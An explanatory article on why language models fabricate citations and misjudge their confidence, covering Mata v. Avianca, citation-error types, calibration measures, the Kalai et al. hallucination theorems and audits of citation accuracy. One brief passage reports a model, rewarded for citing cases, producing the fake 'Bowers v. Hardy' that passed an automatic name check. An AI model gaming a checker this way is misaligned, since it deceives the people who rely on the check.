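# Why language models invent citations and misjudge what they know

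## Language models, citations and calibration: the basics

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found that a New York lawyer, Peter LoDuca, had filed a court paper in March 2023 that relied on nonexistent judicial decisions, which a colleague had obtained from ChatGPT. ChatGPT is an assistant built on a large language model, a neural network that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce more text. Such models answer many questions correctly, but they also produce false statements that read just as fluently. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. One kind of hallucination is a fabricated citation, which refers to a paper, book or court case that does not exist.

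The word "hallucination" has critics. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) but concede that the phenomenon has little in common with human misperception. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with inventions, without intending to deceive. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 for "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced without regard for the truth. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that "hallucination" makes plain errors sound like the quirks of a mind. Most of the research literature still uses the word.

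### One token at a time

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and less likely words share the rest. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", that word is added to the text, the model runs again on the longer text, and "the" now gets 0.77. The loop repeats until the program draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities at each step, so this model would continue with "all the" about 34% of the time (0.44 × 0.77).

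A setting called temperature controls how often the program chooses a token other than the most probable one. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that users mostly adjust it by feel, to make the text more or less varied. At temperature 1, the program uses the network's probabilities unchanged.

Tokens are often smaller than words. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A model may likewise take several draws to produce a rare surname in a list of references.

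A language model answers a question in the same way, by drawing one token at a time. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the token "Charles" is highly probable, and after "Charles" so is "Darwin". The model does not check a library catalogue. Many assistants can also call a search engine and work from the documents it finds, a method known as retrieval, but those documents are only added to the text that the model uses to draw the next token.

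### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and have it predict each next token. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. After each prediction, an algorithm compares the probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the network to make that token more probable in that context.

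The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. In the example above, the penalty is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with a word with a probability of 0.08. Over many passages, the average penalty is lowest when the probabilities equal the real frequencies. If a context continues with "all" in 44 cases out of 100, the best probability for "all" is 0.44.

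A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a second request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a reasonable continuation of the text but not an explanation.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers continue next-token training on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two candidate responses, and an algorithm makes the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less probable. A further stage rewards correct answers on tasks that a program can check, chiefly in mathematics. Once training relies on rewards, it no longer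 aims to match the frequencies of any text.

Individual pairs in preference data can be odd. In one pair from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the chosen response to "What is malaria?" quotes a page from the US Centers for Disease Control, and the rejected one reads "I don't know what malaria is." In another pair, about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the chosen response opens with an admission of not really knowing and then states something false. Jurafsky and Martin observe that preference training seems to help as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one.

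### The parts of a citation

Each part of a scholarly reference can be checked separately. A real example is Claude E. Shannon, "Prediction and Entropy of Printed English", *Bell System Technical Journal*, volume 30, number 1 (1951), pages 50–64. The article should appear in a list of Shannon's publications, and a catalogue search for its exact title should find it. It should also be in the table of contents for that journal, volume and issue, the page range should match where it starts and ends, and the year should fit the volume. Newer articles usually also have a DOI, a permanent identifier for a single publication. If a reference is sound, every part matches the same article.

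Legal citations are more compact. In "678 F. Supp. 3d 443", 678 is the volume, "F. Supp. 3d" is the reporter and 443 is the first page. A reporter is a series of books that prints court decisions; this one is the third series of the *Federal Supplement*, which carries decisions of US federal trial courts. The citation points to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), the opinion of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York on LoDuca's non-existent cases. A full citation adds the case name, the court and the year. The court keeps the papers of the case under a docket number, here 22-cv-1461.

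Castel used these parts to show that one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was invented. The citation given for it, 925 F.3d 1339, falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court that begins at page 1291. Its docket number belongs to yet another case. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided it confirmed that no party called Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.

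### Three kinds of citation error

A fabricated citation refers to a work or court case that does not exist. An invented example is M. Harlow and T. Okonjo, "Night Shifts and Verbal Recall in Nurses", *Journal of Occupational Memory* 12 (2014), pages 201–219. Neither the article nor the journal exists.

A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets details wrong, such as the author, year or volume. An example would be citing Shannon's "Prediction and Entropy of Printed English" as appearing in volume 27 of the journal, from 1948. The error would be easy to miss because that volume does contain an article by Shannon, the more famous "A Mathematical Theory of Communication".

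A misdescribed source is a real work, correctly cited, that does not contain what the citing text attributes to it. For example, a sentence might cite Shannon's 1951 article as proof that computers predict English letters better than people do, but the article describes a guessing game with human players.

These errors take very different amounts of work to find. Searching for the title exposes many fabrications within a minute. Finding a corrupted citation may require checking every detail. A misdescribed source passes every bibliographic check, so someone has to read the work to find the error.

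Real examples are harder to classify than invented ones. The fake *Varghese* opinion cited other decisions, and when Castel checked them he found all three kinds of error. *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital* does not exist. *Begier v. I.R.S.* exists at the place given but does not discuss the point of bankruptcy law it was cited for. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is less clear. The opinion cited it as a 2008 appeals decision in volume 516 of the *Federal Reporter*, but the Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, and that decision is in volume 516 of a different reporter. A lenient reader would call this a corrupted citation, while a strict one would call it a fabrication because the 2008 decision never happened. Any count of fabricated citations therefore depends on how the counter classifies such cases.

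### Calibration and how to measure it

A false citation does its harm partly because nothing in the wording sets it apart from a true one. A reader could cope better if the assistant attached a confidence to each answer and the confidence meant something. Calibration is the match between stated or implied confidence and how often the answers are right. Suppose two assistants each give 100 answers and put their confidence in every one at 80%:

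| | Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated assistant | 100 | 80% | 80 | 0 points |
| Overconfident assistant | 100 | 80% | 55 | 25 points |

Kalai and colleagues borrow a comparison with weather forecasting to explain calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration can't be judged from one day's weather or from one answer by a language model.

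Calibration differs from accuracy. If the second assistant in the table had stated 55% confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated but no more accurate. Calibration can also be useless. An assistant that is right half the time and attaches "50%" to every answer is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reader tell which answers are wrong.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compresses the comparison into one number. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

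$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins, and *B<sub>m</sub>* the set of answers in bin *m*. Suppose the overconfident assistant also gave 300 answers at 60% confidence, of which 180 were right. The 80% bin contributes 100/400 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and the 60% bin contributes nothing, so the ECE is about 6 percentage points. That looks respectable even though the assistant was badly overconfident on 100 answers. Underconfidence of the same size would also give the same ECE, and a different choice of bins can change the result.

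### Calibrated tokens, calibrated statements, well-timed abstention

People use "calibrated" for three properties that can come apart.

One sense of calibration applies to a pretrained model's token probabilities. They are calibrated if, among all the places where the model gave the next token a probability of 0.44, that token came next about 44% of the time in text like its training text. Pretraining pushes directly towards this, for the reason given above. The definition doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so where the text repeats a popular misconception, a calibrated model will repeat it at a similar rate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a calibrated pretrained model has to make errors.

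A token's probability measures a model's confidence in an answer only when that token is the whole answer, as with the letter in a multiple-choice test. A model asked to name the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of the answer is split among these strings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by drawing 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, grouping them by meaning, and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered without written-out reasoning. Many post-trained models were not, and these were typically overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version with only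 instruction tuning was better calibrated than the version that also had preference training.

Researchers compute that kind of confidence from outside the model. A user sees only words such as "I am 80% sure", and an assistant has the property in the table if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The model generates "80%" token by token, as it does the answer, and nothing in that process forces the figure to match the confidence computed from 50 repeated draws.

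The remaining property is abstaining at the right times, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. The assistant answers when its probability of being right exceeds a set level, the correctness threshold, and otherwise abstains, for example by replying "I don't know". (The preprint's sentence on this reverses the inequality, but its scoring rule makes the intended direction clear.) With a threshold of 75%, the assistant should leave out a reference that has a 60% chance of being right. It does not have to state any percentage.

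An assistant can state its confidence accurately and still fail to abstain, for example by giving a reference that it correctly rates as only 20% likely to be right. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Answers that vary this much count as low confidence by Nakkiran and colleagues' measure, but the model still gave a date each time.

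OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the preprint, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. The preprint's extreme example is a program that avoids hallucination entirely by answering only a fixed list of questions and calculator problems, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. But a model can be confident and wrong, since wrong answers do not always come from random guessing, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. A model that has absorbed a common misconception may give the same false answer in all 50 draws, and a confidence threshold based on agreement between draws will let it through.

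## How a model composes a false reference, and how often it does

Without retrieval, a model writes a reference token by token, like any other text. If training has made the exact words of a real reference highly probable, the model reproduces that reference. Otherwise, it still produces text that looks like a reference.

### From the topic to the page numbers

Suppose a user asks for an early paper on the statistics of written English. Shannon's name appears near that topic in many documents, so the model is very likely to start with it. The real title is "Prediction and Entropy of Printed English", but "Redundancy" would also suit the author and subject as a first word. If the program draws "Redundancy", the model continues from there, perhaps with "Redundancy and Prediction in Written English". The *Bell System Technical Journal* is the obvious journal for Shannon, 1950 fits the period,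 volume 29 fits the year, and a range of fifteen pages fits the journal. Each part is plausible given the parts before it, but the article does not exist.

As a formula, the chance that the model writes a particular reference is a product:

$$P(\text{reference}) = P(\text{authors}\mid\text{topic}) \times P(\text{title}\mid\text{topic, authors}) \times P(\text{journal}\mid\text{all before}) \times P(\text{numbers}\mid\text{all before})$$

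No factor stands for whether the finished string is in a catalogue. A false reference can score well on all four.

Drawing tokens at random is only part of the cause. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) generally set the temperature to 0, so that the program always took the most probable token, and the models still gave mostly false answers about US court cases. If a model has learned the true answer only weakly, a false one can be the most probable continuation.

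### Real names on invented titles

Some parts of a reference occur much more often in training data than others. A productive researcher's name is in hundreds of reference lists, and a journal's name may be in many thousands of references, but the title of an ordinary article may be in only a handful. In-text citations such as "(Shannon, 1951)" also tie a name and a year to a claim without giving a title. The model therefore has plenty of data on the name and the journal, but very little on the title.

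Titles are also longer than names. Suppose, as a simplification, that each token has a 95% chance of being right. A four-token name then comes out right 81% of the time, and a twelve-token title 54% of the time. In practice, a wrong word also makes the words after it more likely to be wrong, as "Redundancy" did above.

The errors people have found fit this account. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge, and looked up all 636 references. Only 2% of the invented articles were in invented journals, but 4 of GPT-3.5's 7 invented chapters, and 3 of GPT-4's 16, were in invented books. The chapter counts are small, but a book's title is about as rare as an article's, so the model has had less chance to learn it than a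 journal's name.

Models get numbers wrong even when the work they cite is real, presumably because one page range is about as plausible as another. GPT-3.5 gave a wrong volume, issue or page number for 34% of the real articles and chapters it cited, but a wrong title for only 6% of the real works. An invented reference can also carry a working DOI. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, followed 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to invented references. Of these, 12 led nowhere and 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have accepted most of them.

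Models mix parts in case citations too. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", whose volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model rewarded for citing cases wrote "Bowers v. Hardy", which closely resembles the landmark *Bowers v. Hardwick* and passed an automatic check of the name's form.

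Prediction alone can reproduce a reference word for word, although Walters and Wilder doubted that it was the only mechanism, reasoning that a pure predictor might get every reference wrong. When a title occurs thousands of times in the training data, each of its words becomes by far the most probable one to follow the last, so the model reproduces the title exactly.

### The first counts

In Walters and Wilder's sample, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 invented 18% of its 414. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. Overall, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors. The topics were broad, like those set for first-year students, which should have made the task easier.

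For case law, the best-known early figures come from Dahl and colleagues, who asked four models direct questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. The rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The questions ranged from whether a case exists to what it decided and how it relates to another case, so a model could get many of them wrong without inventing a case. People sometimes misquote the figures as rates of invented cases.

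### Naser's audit of ten models

A much larger count followed in 2026. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put the same prompts to ten models without search, on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program extracted 69,557 citations from the responses and looked for each in three scholarly databases. It scored the match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year. Naser's main results count anything below 80 as hallucinated:

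| Model | Citations | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
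| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

With the lower threshold, the overall share of citations not found falls from about 42% to about 17%. The difference comes from citations that scored between 65 and 79, which make up 58% of those counted as hallucinated in the main results. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of them, and 71 turned out to be real works. In the terms used here, most citations in this range are corrupted at worst.

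The totals also combine two kinds of prompt, which lowers the rates. Some prompts asked for at least eight papers from memory, while others supplied a list of candidate papers and asked the model to pick five. Models seldom invent citations when they have a list to choose from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), which used such lists, the rate was 0.36% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at most about 1% for any of the eleven models. Naser's response counts imply about 600 list prompts per model. At five picks each, those prompts would account for about 3,000 of GPT-5-mini's 3,555 citations, so its rate from memory alone could be far higher than 11.4%.

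The mixture probably also explains why requests for "recent" work (74.1%) and "seminal" work (55.0%) both gave rates above the overall 42%. This is possible only if the two figures leave out a large group of citations with a much lower rate, and the picks from lists would be such a group. Naser doesn't state how many citations the two figures are based on, but the reported test statistic fits about 23,000, a third of the total, if the two groups were similar in size. The finding that models do worse on recent work is more trustworthy than the exact rates, because it held for all ten models.

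Naser also concludes that fabrication is "prompt-induced", because the models produced no citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't request any. But those prompts told the models not to cite papers, authors or references, so the result shows only that the models followed an instruction. The program that searched the responses also applied stricter criteria than elsewhere, so it would have missed a loose mention of an author and a finding. The result can't show what the models do when a user asks for an essay or a legal brief without mentioning sources, and it doesn't explain why they give some real references and some false ones when asked for them.

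Naser left out the largest models and those specialised in reasoning. The ten models in the table are mostly small or mid-range, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

### Tests of later models

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models from late 2024 and 2025 and checked 331,809 of their references in 40 areas of computer science. The share with no matching title ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Turning on online search and step-by-step reasoning in some runs made no consistent difference.

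The figure for GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with the result in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which put questions from orthopaedic guidelines to the default ChatGPT-5 and counted 195 invented references among 2,736, or 7%. But the tasks differed. Xu and colleagues demanded 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, in narrow fields as well as popular ones, and a model asked for 30 will run out of works it can reproduce. A model's "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the task is reported with it.

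Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used a task closer to ordinary writing. They removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps from memory. A database search matched 70.5% of GPT-5.1's references and 39.5% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. It matched only 86.7% of the human authors' references, so a missing match is weak evidence of invention. The researchers therefore had another model look up 100 unmatched titles from each of these two models. For GPT-5.1, 28 were invented, 51 were real works with garbled titles and 21 were correct titles that the first search had missed. Applying these proportions to all the unmatched references suggests that about 8% of GPT-5.1's references were invented and about 15% had garbled titles. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 44% were invented and 15% had garbled titles. The researchers prompted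 the models to give their best guess when unsure, which must have raised all these figures.

Automatic checks need this kind of second look. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. Spaces lost when text is extracted from a PDF can break a genuine identifier and make it look invented.

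In law, the rate of false citations has not fallen steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the volume and page. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. This is partly because the later models cited more cases per document and went beyond the landmark cases that GPT-3.5 mostly relied on.

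For models from the autumn of 2026, the closest evidence concerns statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) asked models to decide questions taken from Thai court cases and cite the relevant sections of law. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented 1 of 4,940 and Gemini 4 Argon 1 of 3,692, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2%. These rates are much lower than the earlier ones, but a statute section is harder to invent than a paper, because a code numbers its sections in sequence and a wrong number usually matches another real section. The results don't establish that the same models would do as well with articles on an obscure topic.

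### Obscure topics, recent works, smaller models

Linardon and colleagues tested the effect of a topic's familiarity within a single field. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 4 of 68 references on major depression (6%), 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28%) and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%), which is much less studied than depression. Narrower questions had mixed effects. In a review of digital treatments for binge eating, 46% of the references were invented, compared with 17% in a general review of the disorder, but for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher percentage. With only six reviews in all, a single unusual response could change these percentages considerably.

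Larger samples show the same effect of familiarity. Xu and colleagues' rates, averaged over the thirteen models, ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22% overall but 97% in digital libraries. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Niimi that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. We would expect this if a reference has to recur in the training data before a model can reproduce it.

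Models have less to learn from about recent works, which have had less time to gather citations, and works published after the training data was collected are missing from it altogether. In Xu and colleagues' test, 28% of references dated 2000 were false, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. The models supplied these dates, however, so the figures also reflect their tendency to put recent dates on invented works. The pattern is less simple in case law, where Dahl and colleagues found that models did better on newer and more prominent cases, but Legal Dive quotes their suggestion that peak performance "may lag several years behind current legal doctrine".

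Within a model family, larger models invent references at a lower rate. In Naser's audit, Llama 4 Maverick had a lower rate than the smaller Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5-mini had a lower rate than GPT-5-nano, at both thresholds. Release date predicts the rate less reliably, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5.

### Agreement as a filter

True references tend to recur when someone repeats the question, while false ones vary. DeepSeek-V3 varied in the same way when it gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai. Suppose a model gives the right title 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of 100 equally likely invented titles. Two independent runs agree on the right title 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and on the same invented title 0.36% of the time (100 × 0.006 × 0.006). A title that turns up in both runs is therefore right about 98% of the time, compared with 40% for a title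 from one run.

Naser found that titles given by only one of the ten models matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles given by two models and 95.6% for titles given by three or more. In three runs of the same prompt on a single model, titles that appeared once were real 28.6% of the time, and titles that appeared at least twice were real 88.9% of the time.

These percentages probably overstate how reliably agreement between models indicates a real reference. Naser doesn't report excluding the prompts that supplied lists of real papers, and models choosing from the same list will often agree. But Xu and colleagues, who supplied no list, also found that real references recurred across runs much more often than false ones.

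Agreement between models is a useful check only to the extent that their errors are independent. Models from one family share training data, so agreement between them counts for less than agreement between unrelated models. People also copy mistakes from each other. Xu and colleagues found one wrong title for a real paper, "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", in 16 published papers. A model trained on such papers may well repeat the error every time, and so may competing models.

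Keeping only the titles that models agree on also discards some real works. By Naser's figures, about one in six of the titles that only one model gave was real. The real ones are likely to be lesser-known works, which a researcher is least likely to have found already.

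## What next-word prediction explains, and what it leaves unexplained

The popular explanation is that language models invent references because they learn what sounds right rather than what is true, and many cases fit it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match. One organisation with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

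Next-word prediction is a vague explanation for these errors because it doesn't tell us when plausible text will be false. Text that sounds right is usually true, and a pretrained model completes "The capital of France is" correctly because the true answer is also the likely one. A useful explanation would tell us why models rarely misspell words but often invent birthdays, and whether they would still invent birthdays if every sentence in the training data were true.

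Kalai and colleagues give such an account in mathematical form in an article that appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four authors work or used to work for OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

### The "is it valid?" problem

The proof links producing valid text to recognising it. If a model's probabilities don't separate valid texts from false ones well, the model will also produce false ones.

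A finite set of plausible texts, excluding gibberish, contains valid texts (*V*), including "I don't know", and texts with at least one falsehood (*E*). Pretraining text follows a probability distribution *p* and is assumed to contain no falsehoods. The trained model has its own distribution, *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it produces a text from *E*.

Now imagine a classification test. Half of the test texts come from *p*, so they are valid. The other half are falsehoods picked at random from *E*, each with the same chance. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, which labels a text valid if *p̂* gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false texts. The share of test texts that this rule mislabels is err<sub>iiv</sub>, short for "is it valid". Theorem 1 then states:

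$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a probability cut-off of 1/|*E*|. It is the gap between two total probabilities for the texts that the model puts above this cut-off: the probability that the model produces one of them, and the probability that a real text is one of them.

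The proof treats texts above and below the cut-off separately. A false text above it is mislabeled "valid". That text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model produces it with probability above 1/|*E*|, so these texts add at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>. Below the cut-off, the mistakes are valid texts labeled "false". If δ is small, the model produces texts from below the cut-off about as often as they occur in real text. Valid texts can take up only a little of that probability, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must go to false texts.

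A single birthday shows how the terms work. Suppose that real text always gives the person's correct date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Three simple models then compare as follows:

| Model | err<sub>iiv</sub> | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
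| Always gives the right date | 0 | 0 | below 0 | 0 |
| Always writes "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | below 0 | 0 |

The first model has never seen the date, and the theorem gives a figure close to its true error rate. The third model has no more information than the first, but it makes no errors. Its δ is the largest possible because it writes "I don't know" where real text gives a date.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

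Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it lowers the model's average penalty. Suppose a model produces texts from above the cut-off 30% of the time, while real text falls there 40% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the texts above the cut-off by a factor slightly above 1, and shrinking the others to keep the total at 1, would lower the average penalty. The slope of the penalty with respect to this factor is exactly δ in size. If δ is above zero and the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training can still reduce the penalty.

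A small δ is a modest requirement because it concerns one cut-off, whereas expected calibration error combines the gaps in every bin. Even a model that has learned nothing and treats all plausible texts as equally likely has a δ of zero.

A well-fitted pretrained model must therefore make errors wherever its probabilities can't separate valid texts from false ones, even if its training data contains none. A perfect copy of *p* would avoid these errors, but learning one would take a prohibitive amount of data. A model that only repeated its training documents would avoid them too, but its δ would equal the share of real text missing from the training data, so pretraining would push it away from pure repetition.

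It is less certain how small δ is in practice. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* acknowledges that calibration on the letters A to D differs from calibration on whole statements. The experiments in the *Nature* article concern scoring rather than δ. Nakkiran and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that the base models they tested were mostly well calibrated when answers were grouped by meaning, though they too measured something other than δ.

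The theorem explains why models make some kinds of error more than others. Spelling follows patterns that a network can learn from examples, so classifying spellings as right or wrong is easy and the lower bound on the error rate is close to zero. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help in guessing another.

### The singleton rate

Theorem 3 puts a number on this for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, which chance alone determines, independently of every other answer. The training data consists of *N* examples, and each gives either the right answer or "I don't know". A question is a singleton if the data answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

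$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and the formula uses the smallest such number across all questions. The third term accounts for random variation in the sample and shrinks as the sample grows.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, that there are 100 million examples, and that the model is perfectly calibrated. Then

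$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^8}{\sqrt{10^8}} - 0 \;\approx\; 0.2000 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \;\approx\; 0.18$$

If questions come up with the same frequency as in the training data, the model will give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90 and the lower bound is about −0.71, which doesn't exclude any error rate. At this singleton rate, the bound rises above zero only at around 330,000 examples.

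The singleton rate matters because of an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 12 of them are of species recorded only once. The estimated chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is 12%. If one of the 100 sightings is removed at random, its species will be missing from the other 99 only if it was one of those 12 singletons, which happens 12 times in 100. In the same way, the share of facts that appear only once in a model's training data estimates how often the model will be given a fact that does not appear there.

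The errors in the proof all come from questions that the training data never answered, so the proof doesn't show that models hallucinate the facts they saw once. The answers to those questions are random and could be drawn after training, so nothing in the model can depend on them. On those questions the classifier does no better than a coin toss, and Theorem 1 doubles its 50% error rate.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also constructs a calibrated model that remembers every answer it has seen, including the singletons. In the birthday example, this model's error rate is at most about 20%, so the lower bound of 18% is nearly as high as it could be. For small datasets, the bound is much looser than the estimate behind it. With 10,000 samples, the standard guarantee already puts the Good–Turing estimate within about 6 percentage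 points of the true value 99% of the time, so the bound's failure at that size doesn't mean that small datasets are safe.

The same construction shows why adding "I don't know" to the training data wouldn't solve the problem. For a question it has never seen answered, the model abstains exactly as often as writers did on that question in the training data, and otherwise picks an answer at random. How often it abstains therefore doesn't depend on whether the model itself has the answer.

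Kalai and Vempala proved the first version of this bound, which covered neither prompts nor abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. Such sentences help a model predict what somebody might type next, but almost any that it makes up will be false. If half of all such sentences appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of those it produces.

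### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to let them control the training data. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated, and the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

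The 50% figure is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. But Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied widely between kinds of model, so they tested the direction of the effect and not the formula. Some of the hallucinations must also come from a weakness specific to bigram models rather than from missing facts. With the items in this order, a bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can mix up two films it has seen many times.

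They then fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. In one experiment with T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. This made the model overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, but would have kept improving slightly under ordinary training.

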